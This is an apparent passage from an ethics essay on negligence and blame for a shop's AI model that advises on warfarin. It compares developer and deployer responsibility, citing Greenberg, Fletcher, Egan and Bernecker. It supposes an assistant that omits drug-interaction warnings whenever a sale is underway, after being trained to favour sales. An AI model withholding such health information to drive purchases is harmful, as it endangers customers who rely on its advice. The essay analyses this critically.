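Negligence law reaches a similar result without considering what anyone was thinking. Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me?* that a person is legally negligent if she breaches a duty of care to someone and harms that person as a result. A typical example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic to it. In *The Fault of Not Knowing*, Fletcher argues that such inadvertence is a genuine fault and so a proper basis for blame. A shop that lets its AI assistant give advice about warfarin without checking how the assistant handles drug interactions is in much the same position as the doctor.

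The model's developer and the shop that deployed the model may each know only part of the problem. The developer may have tested the model's pharmacology in quizzes, while the shop knows how it instructed the assistant to sell. Unless the developer says otherwise, the shop might reasonably assume that a high score in medicine carries over to its own chats. A developer that knows the model is less accurate in commercial roles but publishes only the quiz score is partly responsible for that assumption. The shop takes on more of the responsibility if the developer clearly warns it.

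Some divisions would protect customers. Egan argues that fragmentation can limit the damage from unreliable beliefs by keeping them from affecting most of what a person does. A shop could sensibly do something similar by stopping suppliers' marketing claims from influencing its assistant's medical answers. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position*, defend some inconsistency in models' moral judgments when there is a recognisable reason for it that users can see. That defence would be hard to apply to an assistant that mentions drug interactions only when nobody is buying anything, because the shop could hardly tell its customers about that pattern.

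How the division arose also matters. Bernecker contrasts someone who loses his memory through no fault of his own with someone who takes a forgetting pill before he does something wrong. The pill doesn't excuse the second person. If the shop deliberately rewarded sales until its assistant stopped recalling drug interactions, the shop would have no excuse either. If it rewarded sales without considering what else the assistant might learn, it would be careless instead, and its carelessness would become harder to excuse with every test it had the chance to run.
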